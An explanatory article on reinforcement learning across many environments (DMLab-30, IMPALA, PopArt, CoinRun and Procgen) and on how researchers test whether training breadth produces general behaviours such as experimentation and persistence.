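# Reinforcement learning across many environments before language-model agents, and the general behaviours it produced

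## Reinforcement learning across many environments, and what counts as a general behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical score for the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely without anyone showing it the correct action. For most of the field's history, researchers trained each system on one game or control problem, and it could do only that. Between 2018 and 2025, several groups, prominently DeepMind and OpenAI, trained single systems on anything from a few dozen simulated tasks to pools of billions. They wanted to know whether variety alone would produce habits that are useful everywhere. The habits that drew most attention were experimentation (trying things to find out how they work) and persistence (continuing towards a goal after a failure).

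### Agents, rewards and memory

An agent is the system that acts, and an environment is the simulated world it acts in. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as the picture on a game screen, and chooses an action, such as a button press. The environment then returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. An episode is one run from start to reset. A task is a goal set within an environment, and a level is one layout of that environment.

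CoinRun is an example of a reinforcement learning environment. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built this simple platform game for the experiments in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of the level, and a coin lies at the far right. The only reward is a fixed amount for touching the coin. The episode ends when the character dies, reaches the coin or has used up 1,000 steps.

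Training aims at the total of future reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. This quantity is the discounted return:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, rewards after the end of the episode count as zero, and $\gamma$, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. Cobbe and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.999 because a perfect player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a CoinRun level. At that setting, a coin 500 steps away counts for about 61% of its value. At 0.99 it would count for less than 1%, giving the agent almost no incentive to go after it.

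An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into actions. In agents trained for breadth, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights. The simplest policy responds only to the current observation. A policy with memory responds to the whole history of the episode so far, either through a recurrent network, which maintains a running summary, or through attention over stored records of earlier steps. Because the weights stay fixed after training, the agent can store what it learns about a new situation only in memory.

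### Training and testing on the same game

Before about 2018, the usual testing ground was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games adapted for learning agents. It was meant to measure general competence across dozens of games, but experiments usually trained a new network on each game and scored it on that same game. The Atari console had no source of random numbers and the emulator was deterministic, so every play began in the same state and the same button presses always led to the same outcome. A program could score well by storing a good sequence of presses and ignoring the screen.

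*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) showed how well an algorithm called the Brute could score by replaying its best past play. The Brute keeps a tree of every history of play it has visited, follows the best one found so far, and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier evaluation, it had outscored the best learning method of the day on 45 of 55 games. The 2017 paper tested it on five games against DQN, the deep-learning agent that had made the benchmark famous. The Brute averaged 6,909 points at Asterix to DQN's 3,501 and also scored higher at Space Invaders, but it scored lower on the other three games and barely scored at all in Freeway. When the researchers made the environment repeat the previous action a quarter of the time instead of carrying out the new one, the Brute's Asterix score fell to 308,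 while DQN's fell only to 3,123.

Unreliable controls catch a stored sequence of presses. They are much less good at catching a network that does react to the screen but has learned only the screens of this one game, and Cobbe and colleagues point to earlier maze experiments in which they often failed to prevent that. For this the remedy is the one that the rest of machine learning had long used, which is to keep some of the data back for testing. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the resulting measure, the generalization gap, as

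$$\text{gap}(\pi) = R(\pi, \text{training levels}) - R(\pi, \text{test levels})$$

where $R$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ on a set of levels. If the two sets are identical the gap is zero by construction, so the old protocol could not have registered memorisation however severe it was. The gap is no use alone, either. An agent that plays at random also has a gap of about zero, which is why the test score has to stand beside it.

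A small experiment in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that memorisation depends on the variety of the training data. It multiplied the rewards by random numbers, which left nothing meaningful to learn. Agents trained on a single random seed (the number that fixes a simulation's random choices) still learned to collect these rewards, but agents trained on 100 seeds could not. Later work on procedurally generated games, whose levels come from an algorithm, measured how many levels an agent needs before memorising stops working.

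### What "breadth" can mean

Researchers have added variety in ways that place quite different demands on an agent. The narrowest way is to add more levels of one game. CoinRun generates each level from a seed, so the supply is practically endless, but the goal is always the same.

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a 3D world built at DeepMind in which the controls and physics stay the same while the goals vary. A goal combines relations such as being near, holding or seeing something, so "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one" is one task and hide-and-seek is another. The agent receives the goal as part of its input, because otherwise it could not tell what earns reward.

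Games can also differ more widely, with the pictures, the rules and the effect of each button all changing from one game to the next. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 such games that share a picture size and a set of 15 actions but little else.

The standard Procgen experiment trains a separate agent for each of the benchmark's 16 games, as the Atari experiments did, so each agent sees many levels of only one game. For general behaviours, the relevant variety is what a single network sees during training, which can be narrow even when the benchmark is broad.

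It has also been much easier to create many levels than many goals. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued as suitable for testing generalization, 42 vary the starting state and only 20 vary the reward. A level generator can easily supply new starting states, whereas new goals require some way of telling the agent what is wanted. The difference matters because an agent trained on ten thousand levels with one goal never has to take the goal into account.

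### What counts as success on something new

An agent's zero-shot performance is its score on a task it never trained on, with its weights unchanged. Fine-tuning means training the agent further on the new task, which changes the weights. About thirty minutes of fine-tuning roughly doubled the XLand agents' scores on a set of hand-made tasks. With in-context adaptation, the weights stay fixed and the agent improves at the new task by using information in its memory.

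Zero-shot performance and in-context adaptation overlap, because a policy with memory can adapt within its first episode. Kirk and colleagues explicitly allow for this in their definition of the zero-shot problem, which forbids further training on the test levels but lets the policy adapt within the episode if that raises its score. Letting the agent attempt the same task repeatedly separates the two. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's paper on the Adaptive Agent, does this by resetting the task between runs without clearing the agent's memory. It counts the score with a single run as zero-shot generalization, and the improvement in the last run's score as the agent gets more runs, up to thirteen, as adaptation.

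That improvement is better evidence of experimentation than the first score. An agent that spends its first run finding out how things work may well score badly on that run, and a high first score can come without any experimenting if the task resembles something in training. Gains from fine-tuning are even weaker evidence, because the training algorithm is doing the learning.

### General heuristics, and a locked door

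A general heuristic is a way of acting that helps on many unrelated tasks. Jumping over a pit in CoinRun is a narrower skill, since it is useless where there are no pits. Looking around an unfamiliar room before moving is a better candidate. Stooke and colleagues described similar behaviours as "generally applicable, rather than optimal for any specific task", and one of their examples is an agent that seeks out another player to gather information, whatever its own goal. In practice, it can be hard to tell a general heuristic from a narrower skill. Finding a way around walls helps with nearly every XLand task, but that may be only because nearly all of them have walls.

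Experimentation is acting to find out how the environment responds, then using the result to choose the next action. Persistence is continuing towards a goal after failed attempts or obstacles, trying new methods if the old ones do not work. An agent that acts at random and ignores the results is therefore not experimenting, and an agent that keeps repeating a failed action is not persisting, though their behaviour can look similar.

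An agent is in a locked room with five keys on the floor, one of which fits the door. A stubborn agent keeps pushing the door until the episode ends. A random agent tries whatever it picks up on the lock, sometimes the same key twice. A methodical agent tries each key once and stops when the door opens. The stubborn agent is not persistent in the sense just given, because it never changes its means. The random agent is harder to rule out, since it often escapes. Even if it tries only keys, it needs five tries on average and has about a one in three chance of still being inside after five. The methodical agent needs three on average and never more than five. In a long episode both will usually escape, so the final score hardly distinguishes them, but only the random agent retries keys that have already failed. The methodical agent needs memory if the room looks the same after each failure,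 because its current observation doesn't show which keys it has tried.

### Three tests

Saying that breadth produced a general heuristic takes more than a video of an agent behaving sensibly. The behaviour should pass three tests.

A general behaviour should appear on held-out tasks, which the agent never trained on. An agent that tries every key on a door could be repeating a routine that training rewarded. The evidence for a general behaviour is stronger if the same agent also works through a row of unfamiliar levers. Held-out tasks also differ in how closely they resemble the training tasks. The Adaptive Agent paper used 1,000 test tasks from the same generator as the training tasks, plus a smaller set that people wrote by hand to require particular kinds of adaptation. Success on the hand-written tasks is better evidence of generality, although people may unintentionally write tasks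 that suit the agent.

A general behaviour such as trying out keys should depend on what the agent knows, meaning the information in its observations and memory. The agent should stop trying keys once it is told which one fits, or once the door is open. A random agent fails this test because it would keep picking things up in front of an open door. In XLand, an agent had to arrange three cubes so that some were close together and others apart. It shuffled them for most of a minute, then left them alone once the arrangement met the goal. The agent never observes its reward, so it had to recognise success from what it saw. This suggests that its behaviour depended on what it knew, but it is a single episode, and an agent that stopped for an unrelated reason would look the same. A stronger test would compare many runs in which the relevant facts are hidden with many in which they are shown.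 The simulator behind the Adaptive Agent allows this comparison, because its designers can hide the rules of a task from the agent or display them.

A general behaviour should become stronger as the variety of training tasks increases, with the amount of training held fixed. Agents trained on more tasks usually also get more training, and often a larger network, so the extra training or size may explain the difference. Cobbe and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every CoinRun agent 256 million steps, whether it had 100 levels to practise on or an unlimited supply. The Adaptive Agent's developers compared a pool of 200 million tasks (4,000 worlds combined with 50,000 games) with one of 25 billion (50,000 worlds and 500,000 games), using networks of the same size, and the larger pool gave higher scores on test tasks. Since both worlds and games increased, the comparison doesn't show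 whether new layouts or new goals caused the improvement. It also measured scores rather than experimentation. To show that experimentation passes this test, someone would have to measure it directly, for instance by counting how often an agent repeats an attempt that has already failed, and show that the count improves as variety increases. There is good reason to expect that it would, since an agent that cannot know the rules in advance gains by testing them, but the comparison of scores did not measure this.

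Agents built on large language models are first trained to predict enormous amounts of human text, which often describes people experimenting and persisting, such as by trying one key after another to open a lock. It is still unclear whether reinforcement learning on many different tasks adds to the experimentation and persistence the agents learn from that text, and what goals they end up pursuing with those habits.

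## DMLab-30: one agent trained on thirty tasks

In February 2018 DeepMind released DMLab-30, a set of thirty tasks, along with an agent that learned all of them with a single network. The tasks take place in DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D world built on the engine of the shooting game *Quake III Arena*. Eight involve searching mazes for goals or objects. Five are set in rooms, including a puzzle with keys and doors. In four the agent must follow written instructions or answer written questions, and in another four it plays laser tag against scripted opponents. Four more imitate laboratory experiments from psychology, three involve foraging in natural-looking terrain, and two require planning a path through a maze where moves cannot be undone.

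According to DeepMind's *Scalable agent architecture for distributed training*, the designers made the tasks as varied as they could but kept the actions and the observation format the same so that one network could play them all. The agent is not told which task it is playing, so it has to work out from its observations whether it is in a laser tag arena or a field of mushrooms.

### Actors, a learner and the lag between them

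Training on thirty tasks takes a huge amount of experience, since the best methods of the time could use a billion frames on a single task. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) separates play from learning. Many copies of the agent, called actors, play at the same time, with a fixed number assigned to each task. Each actor fetches the latest weights, plays for a set number of steps, and sends a central learner a record of its observations, actions and rewards, along with the probability it gave each action. The learner groups records from many actors into batches and updates the network. In A3C, the older method DeepMind used for comparison, each worker calculated its own weight changes and sent those instead. IMPALA took about 10 hours to reach a score on DMLab-30 that A3C approached after seven and a half days.

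The actors don't wait for the learner, so by the time a record is used, the learner may have updated the policy several times. The record then shows what an older policy did. A correction called V-trace adjusts for this when the learner estimates how much future reward to expect from a situation $x_s$:

$$v_s = V(x_s) + \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^{k}\,(c_s c_{s+1}\cdots c_{s+k-1})\,\rho_{s+k}\,\delta_{s+k}$$

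$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t), \qquad \rho_t = \min(\bar\rho, u_t), \qquad c_t = \min(\bar c, u_t)$$

$V(x_s)$ is the network's current value estimate, and $v_s$ is the corrected estimate that it trains towards. The term $\delta_t$ is the prediction error, which is the reward plus the estimated value of the next situation, minus the estimated value of the current one. The formula adds up these errors over the next $n$ steps, discounting later ones by $\gamma$. The weights $\rho_t$ and $c_t$ both come from the ratio $u_t$, which is the probability of the action at step $t$ under the learner's current policy divided by its probability under the actor's older policy. $\rho_t$ scales the error at its own step, while the product of the $c$ terms (equal to 1 when $k=0$) controls how strongly later errors affect $v_s$.

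Suppose an actor turned left with probability 0.5, and the current policy would do so with probability 0.1. The ratio is 0.2, so the surprise at that step and every later surprise are multiplied by 0.2 before they affect the estimate for that step. If the current policy would instead turn left with probability 0.9, the ratio is 1.8, and the caps $\bar\rho$ and $\bar c$, both set to 1 in the experiments, reduce it to 1. Without caps, a product of many such ratios could become very large. The caps introduce a bias, because the estimates then describe a policy between the actor's and the current one.

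Espeholt and colleagues trained separate agents on five DeepMind Lab tasks with and without the V-trace correction. The agents with V-trace did better on all five tasks, and much better on some. In one laser tag task, the average return was 31.3 with V-trace and 5.0 without any correction.

### A two-point lead

Raw scores on the thirty tasks have different scales, so Espeholt and colleagues used the capped human-normalised mean:

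$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{k=1}^{30}\min\left(1,\ \frac{a_k - r_k}{h_k - r_k}\right)$$

Here $a_k$, $r_k$ and $h_k$ are the scores of the agent, of random play and of a human on task $k$. *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that each task's score is capped at 100% because an agent with superhuman reactions could otherwise get a high average from a few tasks where speed helps.

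A single A3C agent scored 23.8%. Thirty IMPALA agents, each trained on one task, averaged 44.5%. One IMPALA agent trained on all thirty tasks scored 46.5%, and 49.4% with population-based training, which trains a group of agents in parallel and adjusts their training settings according to which are doing best.

The experts had no population-based training, so the fair comparison is with the single agent trained without it, which scored 46.5% to the experts' 44.5%. Espeholt and colleagues reported only the best agent of each kind, with no range across repeated runs, so it is hard to rule out luck as the cause of a two-point lead. They also chose the experts' training settings for all thirty tasks together. Experts tuned for their own tasks would probably have done better, and might have erased the lead.

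The differences between tasks are much larger than the averages show. The percentages below are uncapped and calculated from the raw scores. The multi-task agent is the one with population-based training, so part of its advantage here comes from tuning.

| Task | Expert | Multi-task agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Select an object from a description | 83% | 152% |
| Carry out a random instruction | −17% | 28% |
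| Laser tag, three opponents, large map | 1% | 23% |
| Laser tag, three opponents, small map | 61% | 36% |
| Find goals in a large maze | 42% | 64% |
| Forage on a fixed large map | 94% | 29% |
| Visual search | 0% | 0% |

The multi-task agent beat the expert on 19 tasks, tied on three and lost on eight. Espeholt and colleagues point to the language and laser tag tasks as examples of positive transfer, where learning one task helps with another. All four language tasks improved. The gains in laser tag were small. On three of the four laser tag tasks, the experts learned almost nothing, while the multi-task agent reached between 4% and 23% of human performance. On the fourth, it did worse than the expert. A beginner in laser tag rarely scores, so an agent trained only on that task gets little reward to learn from. The multi-task agent could first learn to see and move in the mazes, which may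 be why it made any progress.

The maze-searching tasks added about 4.4 points to the multi-task agent's lead in average score, more than the language tasks (3.2) or the laser-tag tasks (0.5). The foraging tasks reduced it by 3.6.

### Atari, where sharing hurt

Espeholt and colleagues also trained one agent on all 57 Atari games, with 200 million frames of each. *IMPALA* reports a median human-normalised score of 59.7% for this agent and 191.8% for separate experts with the same deep network. The multi-task agent scored less than a third as much even though the tuning favoured it this time, since it had population-based training and the experts used one fixed group of settings.

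Part of the trouble with Atari was the size of the rewards. Another possible explanation is that Atari games have less in common. The DMLab-30 tasks share a camera view, controls and physics, while *Pong* and *Ms. Pac-Man* share little except the console.

The size of each weight update depends on the error, the difference between the return the agent got and the return it expected. Suppose two games share a network. In game A the agent expected 8 points and got 10, an error of 2. In game B it expected 1,600 and got 2,000, an error of 400. If A's experience calls for raising a shared weight and B's calls for lowering it, the weight goes down by 398 units and the agent gets worse at A. B outweighs A only because its scores are larger. This is a form of interference, in which learning one task damages performance on another.

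The usual remedy was to clip rewards, so that any large reward counted as 1. Clipping changes the goal, because an agent that gets 1 for every reward learns to collect rewards often and ignores their size. Returns also still differ between games that give a reward every second and games that give one every minute. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) noted in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* that as an agent improves at a game, its returns there grow and so does the size of its updates, which no fixed scaling can allow for in advance.

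PopArt keeps a running mean $m_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the returns for each task $i$. The network predicts a normalised value $n_i$, from which the ordinary estimate follows as $V_i(x) = \sigma_i n_i(x) + m_i$. The error that drives learning becomes

$$\frac{G - m_i}{\sigma_i} - n_i(x) = \frac{G - V_i(x)}{\sigma_i}$$

where $G$ is the return. If returns typically vary by 2 points in game A and 400 in game B, both errors in the example become 1, and the two games pull equally hard on the shared weight.

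There is a catch. Whenever $m_i$ and $\sigma_i$ change, every value estimate for that task would change with them, even though the agent has learned nothing. PopArt therefore adjusts the weights $w$ and offset $b$ of the last layer at the same moment, with primes marking the new values:

$$w' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w, \qquad b' = \frac{\sigma b + m - m'}{\sigma'}$$

Putting these into the formula for $V_i$ gives the same estimate as before. The agent uses the task's identity only to estimate values during training, so once trained it still has to recognise each task itself.

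PopArt raised the median on Atari-57 from 59.7% to 110.7%. With the original, unclipped rewards, the median rose from 0.3% to 107.0%, so the plain agent had learned almost nothing on at least half the games. Hessel and colleagues checked whether the extra value outputs, one per task, explained the gain. An agent with those outputs but no normalisation did slightly worse than plain IMPALA. PopArt closed about two fifths of the gap to the 2018 experts, leaving about three fifths to be explained by other causes.

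On DMLab-30, PopArt raised the test score from 58.4% to 72.8%. The baseline was higher than the earlier 49.4% because Hessel and colleagues first gave the agent more actions, after noticing that some tasks were impossible with the original set. They compared PopArt with other multi-task agents, not with new single-task experts, so the result gives little evidence on whether training one agent on all the tasks still improved performance.

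### What later work found about interference

Two tasks' updates can be equal in size but still point in opposite directions. Researchers measure this with the inner product of the tasks' gradients, where a gradient lists the weight changes that would improve a task fastest. A positive product means that a small step for one task also helps the other, a negative product means it harms the other, and zero means it has little or no effect. PCGrad is a method that removes the conflicting part of each gradient. CAGrad adds a guarantee of convergence but needs more computation, according to *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025). Separate agents remained the standard for comparison. *Fantastic Multi-Task Gradient Updates and How to Find Them In a Cone* (2025) used ten of them as the approximate ceiling for ten robot-arm tasks.

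Some of the damage in 2018 may have come from small networks. IMPALA's larger network had 1.6 million weights. In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) trained value networks of up to a billion weights on benchmarks covering 283 tasks, mostly simulated robot control. Gradient conflicts became rarer as the networks grew. On twenty humanoid-robot tasks, their multi-task agent learned from about half as much experience as single-task agents. Normalising rewards helped only partly, and learning became steadier when they also had the network predict a distribution over possible returns. Unlike IMPALA, their agent receives a learned label for each task, which makes its problem easier.

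Poor perception can also be mistaken for interference between tasks. On the foraging task with a fixed large map, the multi-task IMPALA agent scored 29%, while the expert scored 94%. In *Bootstrap Latent-Predictive Representations for Multitask Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a later agent trained on all of DMLab-30 scored 41.7% on that task with reinforcement learning alone, and 93.3% when it was also trained to predict internal representations of its future observations. The agent was still learning the other 29 tasks with the same network, so interference from them cannot have been the whole problem.

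Reward imbalance is still a problem. *CDCP* (2026), on learning several tasks from recorded data, reweights the tasks because their losses differ in size and shrink at different speeds. Conflicting weight updates seem to be less of a problem for language models. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on maths, science, logic and code. Reinforcement learning on each subject changed the weights in almost perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity around 0.00001, while supervised training on example answers gave 0.1 or more. The reinforcement learning algorithm standardises the reward within each group of answers to the same question, much as PopArt does within each task. Even so, training on the four subjects in turn raised scores by 24.9% on average, compared with only 12.6% for training on them together. Zhu and colleagues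 suggest gradient imbalance as one possible reason but did not test it.

Another option is to train a specialist for each task and then train one model to imitate them all. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) uses a calculation to explain why this may reduce conflict between tasks. Imitation roughly scales down each task's gradient, which also shrinks the inner product between gradients. If two gradients halve, their inner product falls to a quarter. The angle between them stays the same, so some of the benefit may come from taking smaller steps.

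### Shared skills, little evidence on new tasks

DMLab-30 provides only weak evidence on whether behaviour strengthens with more varied training. Espeholt and colleagues compared training on one task with training on thirty but tested no number in between, and a fair comparison showed a difference of two points. Nauman and colleagues varied the number of training tasks and found that scores rose with it when the tasks shared a robot body. Those scores measured performance, and neither team counted how often an agent tried something new after a failure.

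It is also hard to tell whether the agent's behaviour depended on what it had found out. Its 94% on finding goals in a small maze would be difficult to reach without remembering the maze, but memory can't be distinguished from good search habits by a score alone. *Sample Factory* (2020), which brought DMLab-30 training down to one machine with four GPUs, mentions the emergence of complex behaviours as a reason to train on many tasks, but its own result on the suite was again an average score.

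The evidence on held-out performance is the most limited, because DMLab-30 mostly scores agents on the tasks they trained on. Many of those tasks generate new layouts, so agents can't score well just by memorising a route, but the kind of goal is familiar. Only two tasks have separate test versions. On the one about collecting good objects, the multi-task agent reached 58% of human performance and the expert 90%. On the one about delayed effects, they reached 3% and 9%. These results give no sign that training on many tasks helped generalization, but they don't prove that it harmed it, because the multi-task agent may have been worse at the training versions too.

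PopArt averaged 73.5% on the training versions and 72.8% on the test versions, but 28 of the 30 tasks are the same in both averages. If the agent scored the same on those 28 both times, its scores on the other two fell by about ten points each. For the agent without PopArt, the drop was about 33 points each.

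## CoinRun and Procgen: how many levels an agent needs to generalize

The DMLab-30 experiments left open how behaviour changes as variety grows. In 2018, a team at OpenAI tested this by varying the number of levels within a single game. This is a much narrower kind of variety than DMLab-30's, but the team could raise the number of levels from a hundred to about two million while keeping the amount of training the same.

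### Nine agents, one game

CoinRun is a platform game with one coin at the far right of each level. The levels differ a lot in difficulty. The generator picks a difficulty setting from 1 to 3 and uses it to set how many sections a level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. Some obstacles move, and touching any obstacle kills the character.

Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents on CoinRun for 256 million steps each. Eight had fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and each episode used a random level from the agent's set. The ninth got a newly generated level every episode and played about two million of them. If the agent with 100 levels had episodes as long as the ninth agent's, it would have played each level about 20,000 times. The team ran the experiment five times, with new training sets each time. They then scored the agents on training levels and on unseen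 ones, with no further training.

They ran these experiments with two networks, a three-layer one that was common in Atari research and the deeper one from IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels the agents completed.

| Training levels | Smaller network, training levels | Smaller network, unseen levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, unseen levels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
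| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, the smaller network scored 99.5% on those levels and 66.8% on unseen ones, a generalization gap of 32.7 points. Cobbe and colleagues describe the overfitting as substantial below 4,000 levels, and even at 4,000 the smaller network had a gap of about 12 points. At 16,000 the gap was under two points, but the agent still did slightly worse on unseen levels than one trained on an unlimited number of levels.

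The larger network closed most of the gap by 4,000 training levels. With only 100, it did no better than the smaller network on unseen levels, so its extra size helped only when there was enough variety to learn from.

The number of levels an agent needs also depends on the game. Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment with randomly generated mazes in which the agent sees only the cells around it. Agents trained on 16,000 mazes still scored about 12 points lower on unseen mazes than on the training ones, and this gap had nearly closed by 64,000.

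### Sixteen games on one scale

Procgen extended the experiment to sixteen games, including StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter, and Miner, in which a robot digs for diamonds while boulders fall around it. For each game, Cobbe and colleagues trained separate agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, each for 200 million steps. Agents overfitted strongly to the small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and on new ones.

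OpenAI's release announcement, *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), gives a lower figure of 500 to 1,000 levels. Agents begin to generalize at roughly that point, but closing the gap between training and test performance can take 10,000 levels. Training one agent on one game took about 24 hours on a graphics processor, so the full experiment required too much computing time for everyday use. The team therefore recommended training on 500 levels as the standard test.

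Scores in the sixteen games have different ranges, so Cobbe and colleagues convert each game's average return $R$ to a normalised return:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

$R_{\min}$ is the score of an agent trained with its view of the game blanked out. $R_{\max}$ is usually the highest possible score. For StarPilot and one other game, where the practical maximum isn't obvious, it is the score an agent reached after 8 billion steps of training.

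For example, suppose an agent averages 9 on its CoinRun training levels and 7 on unseen ones. The coin is worth 10 points, so the agent completes 90% of the training levels and 70% of the new ones. In Procgen's standard version of CoinRun, $R_{\min}$ is 5 and $R_{\max}$ is 10. The normalised returns are $(9-5)/5 = 0.8$ and $(7-5)/5 = 0.4$, so the generalization gap is 0.4. The normalised return on new levels is only 0.4 because a blind agent already completes half of them. In StarPilot, where the scale runs from 1.5 to 35, the same two-point difference would be a gap of only 0.06.

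Some Procgen scores come from agents trained on the unlimited supply of levels, so there is no gap between training and test levels to measure. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) tested Dreamer this way. Dreamer learns to predict its environment and practises inside its own predictions, and it beat two specialised algorithms on Procgen after 50 million steps. This result shows how fast Dreamer learns, not how well it copes with a limited set of levels.

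In *Stack more levels*, the closest recent repeat of the level-count experiment, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) trained agents on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 generated *Super Mario Bros.* levels and tested them on 1,000 new ones. They also used three kinds of reward. All agents earned points for progress and winning, while "killers" earned extra for defeating enemies and "collectors" earned extra for coins and power-ups. The table shows the share of new levels won.

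| Training levels | Progress only | Killer | Collector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 9% | 22% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 46% | 54% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 82% | 75% |
| 50,000 | 65% | 68% | 86% |

Between 10,000 and 50,000 levels, one kind of agent stopped improving, one kept improving, and the kind that killed enemies got worse, so there was no single number at which more levels stopped helping. Arimura and colleagues suggest that the enemy-killing agents got worse because every agent trained for the same total number of steps. With 50,000 levels, an agent practises each level less, and fighting enemies may take more practice than running past them.

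The win rates also overstate how reliably an agent wins, because a level counted as won if any of ten attempts succeeded. An agent with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt would win 89% of levels under this rule.

### What better networks and added randomness changed

Cobbe and colleagues tested several standard methods for reducing overfitting, using 500 CoinRun levels. They penalised large weights, switched off random parts of the network during training, rescaled the signals inside it, and covered random rectangles of the picture with colour. Each method helped, but combining three of them was only slightly better than using one, which suggests that they addressed much the same weakness.

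Making the agent's actions more random helped more than any of these. Cobbe and colleagues either replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones or rewarded it for keeping its choices unpredictable, and both methods raised scores on unseen levels by a similar amount. They expected the benefit to vary between games and to be smaller in games that are already unpredictable.

Larger networks did better in both sets of experiments. On CoinRun, a version of the IMPALA network with more layers and twice the width improved on the original, with diminishing returns beyond that. On Procgen, networks two and four times as wide, with roughly four and sixteen times as many weights, learned faster and generalized better. The three-layer network, which had completed 90% of unseen CoinRun levels, almost completely failed to learn on Procgen.

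Later work found that the arrangement of the weights can matter as much as their number. The IMPALA network turns the picture into a coarse grid of detected features, then passes every grid position separately to the next layer. That layer holds most of the weights, about 73% in a network of double width. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, averaged each feature over the whole grid instead. They had noticed that the layer might be unnecessary when a programming mistake shrank it to a tiny fraction of its size and the agent still played well. Their largest network scored 17% higher on unseen Procgen levels than the largest ordinary one, with 35% fewer weights. The gains were biggest in games where the view doesn't follow the player, probably because averaging makes the network less sensitive to exactly where on the screen an object appears.

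Agents also generalize better when they see the game at higher resolution. Procgen normally gives agents an image of 64 by 64 pixels, in which it can be hard to tell which way a fish or a spaceship is facing. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) rendered all sixteen games at up to 112 by 112 pixels. With 200 training levels, most of their agents reached a normalised score of about 0.9 on those levels. On unseen levels, the best agent with the averaging step scored 0.674, at the highest resolution, and the best ordinary IMPALA network scored 0.527. For the widest network with the averaging step, the gap between training and unseen levels was about 0.3 at 48 by 48 pixels, the lowest resolution tested, and 0.23 at 112 by 112, so low resolution accounted for only part of the gap.

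### Why more levels can raise training scores

In many Procgen games, once the set of training levels is large enough, adding more raises the agent's training score. In supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, a larger training set usually lowers the training score because there is more to memorise.

The clearest numbers come from CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant of CoinRun that Cobbe and colleagues built in 2018. Several coins are scattered across platforms, and the agent may have to backtrack to find them all. Every agent trained for two billion steps.

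| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on unseen levels |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

The training score falls as the number of training levels grows to 1,600, then climbs above where it started. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the climb to an implicit curriculum. The generated levels vary in difficulty but aren't sorted by it. An untrained agent moves almost at random and finds rewards mainly on the easy levels. If what it learns there also works elsewhere, it can get further on harder levels and find more rewards to learn from.

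This helps only if what the agent learns on one level carries over to others. With 100 levels, an agent can do well by learning each layout separately. With 1,600, there may be too many layouts to learn that way but too few to make the agent learn general skills, which would explain why the score is lowest there. With 100,000, practice on any level also helps the agent on the others.

An experiment with single levels supports part of this account. For each of eight Procgen games, Cobbe and colleagues picked one hard level on which random play is extremely unlikely to find any reward. Their standard agent trained on that level alone for 200 million steps and scored zero in all eight games. An agent that also trains on easier levels can find reward there and begin learning.

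But Cobbe and colleagues chose those levels for their difficulty, so the result is weak evidence about typical ones. They also didn't train agents on thousands of uniformly hard levels, which would show whether the mixture of difficulties explains the benefit of more levels. More levels might help for another reason, such as making it harder for the network to settle early on behaviours that work in only a few places.

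### The same levels in the same order

Many older video games present their levels in a fixed order, and an agent that gets through the first few appears to be learning the game. To test whether such agents are learning the game, Cobbe and colleagues gave them a fixed sequence of levels in Procgen's easier setting. Every episode started on the first level, the agent moved on each time it completed a level, and any failure ended the episode. The sequence had no end, but agents rarely got past the twentieth level in any game.

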